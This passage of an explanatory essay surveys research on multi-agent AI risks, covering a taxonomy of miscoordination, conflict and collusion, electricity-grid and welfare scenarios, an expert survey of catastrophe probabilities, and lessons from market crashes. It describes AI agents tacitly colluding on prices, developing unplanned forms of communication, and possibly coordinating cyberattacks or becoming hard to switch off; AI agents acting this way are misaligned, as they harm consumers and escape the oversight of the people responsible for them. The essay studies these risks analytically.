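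Bansal and colleagues let any agent in their simulation find and contact any other, because they want to avoid "walled gardens" that lock customers in to one company. Tomašev and colleagues instead want barriers around agent markets for safety. The two aims are partly compatible, since an exchange can be open to many competing firms and still have the power to stop trading. But whoever controls the barriers could also use them to keep competitors out.

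### How researchers classify the risks

Darius and colleagues consider *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) the work closest to their own. Hammond and colleagues divide failures according to what the agents are trying to achieve:

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents want the same outcome but fail to bring it about together.
- **Conflict** occurs when they want different outcomes.
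- **Collusion** occurs when they cooperate in a way that people do not want.

The pricing experiments belong under collusion, and the two Wikipedia bots that kept changing the same links are a mild case of conflict. The Flash Crash is harder to place, because most of the programs had no aim that involved the others. It fits better under destabilising dynamics, one of seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues list separately from collusion and conflict. The others include network effects, selection pressures and a lack of shared information. Classifying failures by agents' aims may work better for AI agents that negotiate than for simple programs that only react to prices.

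Darius and colleagues focus on failures that could harm a large part of society, and work through one scenario about an electricity grid and another about social welfare. In the grid scenario, trading agents might follow the herd or tacitly collude over energy prices, and agents might develop unplanned forms of communication. Differences between agents might also make prices chaotic. If so, variety is not a complete remedy for monoculture, although it makes identical mistakes less likely.

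In the welfare scenario, the interacting agents end up scoring people's social behaviour, though no one intended this. The failure would be slow, more like overcharging than a crash. Darius and colleagues built both scenarios from existing research, not from observed accidents, so they show how such failures could happen but not how likely they are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found only limited evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems. Few such failures may have occurred, few independently owned agents may have interacted, or nobody may have been in a position to see the failures. Agents that work across many websites and companies leave no single record like the one investigators had for the Flash Crash.

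The Bank of England's November 2026 warning about agents shows that official concern has grown since then, but it does not establish that agents have caused a market-wide failure like the one in 2010.

### What 272 experts expect

With so few observed cases, expert opinion is one of the main sources on how serious the risk might be. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. The survey had three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their answers.

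Multi-agent risks were one of the 24 categories, and 109 of the experts claimed expertise in them. Saeri and colleagues define these risks as harms that come from agents' incentives, such as conflict and collusion, or from the structure of the system the agents form, such as a failure that spreads from one agent to the next.

Multi-agent risks did not rank among the five most severe, which were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between AI developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. The experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Multi-agent risks were not among the five that stayed above 10%, so their estimated chance was between about 5% and 10%.

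Those figures are high for an outcome that the study defines as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. But they are averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for the survey may be more worried than their peers.

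The financial threshold is also hard to apply to a market crash. The Flash Crash briefly wiped out eight times that amount. Two experts could agree on the chance of another such crash and still give different answers, depending on whether they counted a temporary fall as a loss.

The experts disagree about what kind of problem this is. One fears that society will come to depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to switch them off to find a fault. Another sees multi-agent systems as a catalyst for other risks, and thinks controls on deployed AI systems could prevent groups of agents from coordinating cyberattacks. The market cases suggest that such controls would help with a failure like Knight's, but not with one like the booksellers', where each program followed its own rule.

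Another expert's comment most closely matches the market record. The expert doubts that a single superintelligent system will be the main danger in the next five years, and expects an ecosystem of many narrow, "proto-agentic" AIs that each pursue a goal such as maximising profit or managing a power grid. The expert predicts many smaller harms to the economy and society, and a less all-or-nothing outcome than a single superintelligence would bring.

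The experts also disagreed about whether the companies that provide computing power and data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. One suggested that these companies require proof of identity before an agent can make a sensitive request. This would work much like a broker's control over access to an exchange. It could keep out impostors and help investigators trace a failure, but two identified agents could still drive each other's prices up.

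The study's official summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warns that guardrails on AI models alone may not be enough to deal with risks that come from the structure of an industry, such as competition between companies. Interaction failures in markets present the same difficulty, because a guardrail on one model cannot cover what other owners' models do.

### The case for worrying less

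The market cases can also be read as fairly reassuring. Share prices recovered within half an hour of the Flash Crash, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Knight's loss fell mainly on its own shareholders. Nobody appears to have paid $23.7 million for the fly book. Exchanges also handle enormous numbers of trades between independently owned programs every day, and crashes like the one on 6 May 2010 are very rare.

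This is a strong argument against assuming that every large collection of programs will eventually cause a catastrophe. But some losses are permanent even when markets recover on average. Anyone who sold Procter & Gamble shares at the bottom of the Flash Crash, for example, had to accept the loss. In August 2007, a fund that had to sell before the rebound could not recover with the others.

The markets also recovered for reasons that may not apply to other AI services. Investors had good reasons, independent of the day's trading, to believe that Accenture was worth more than a cent a share, so buyers returned. In the bridge example, the only standard was the last design that had passed, so the amount of steel would not rise again unless the town's engineers made their own calculations.

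Exchanges could reverse trades because shares and money are easy to return, but many other actions are harder to undo. If a chain of AI services sends confidential medical records to the wrong people, no authority can make the recipients forget them. In such cases, limiting what each service can do without human approval would be more useful than a rule for cancelling mistakes afterwards.

Most of the reassuring cases ended quickly because somebody noticed them. Tacit collusion can last much longer. Drivers paid more because neighbouring petrol stations had adopted pricing software, but there was no crash to notice, and no exchange cancelled their purchases. If AI agents cause harm mainly in this way, the quick recovery of share prices in 2010 is a poor guide to how long the harm would last.

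Some services can also pause more easily than others. Customers of a translation service can usually wait an hour while its owner looks for a fault. A hospital or an electricity grid cannot stop for that long without a backup, and the 2010 crash showed that when many firms pause at once as a precaution, they can make an emergency worse.
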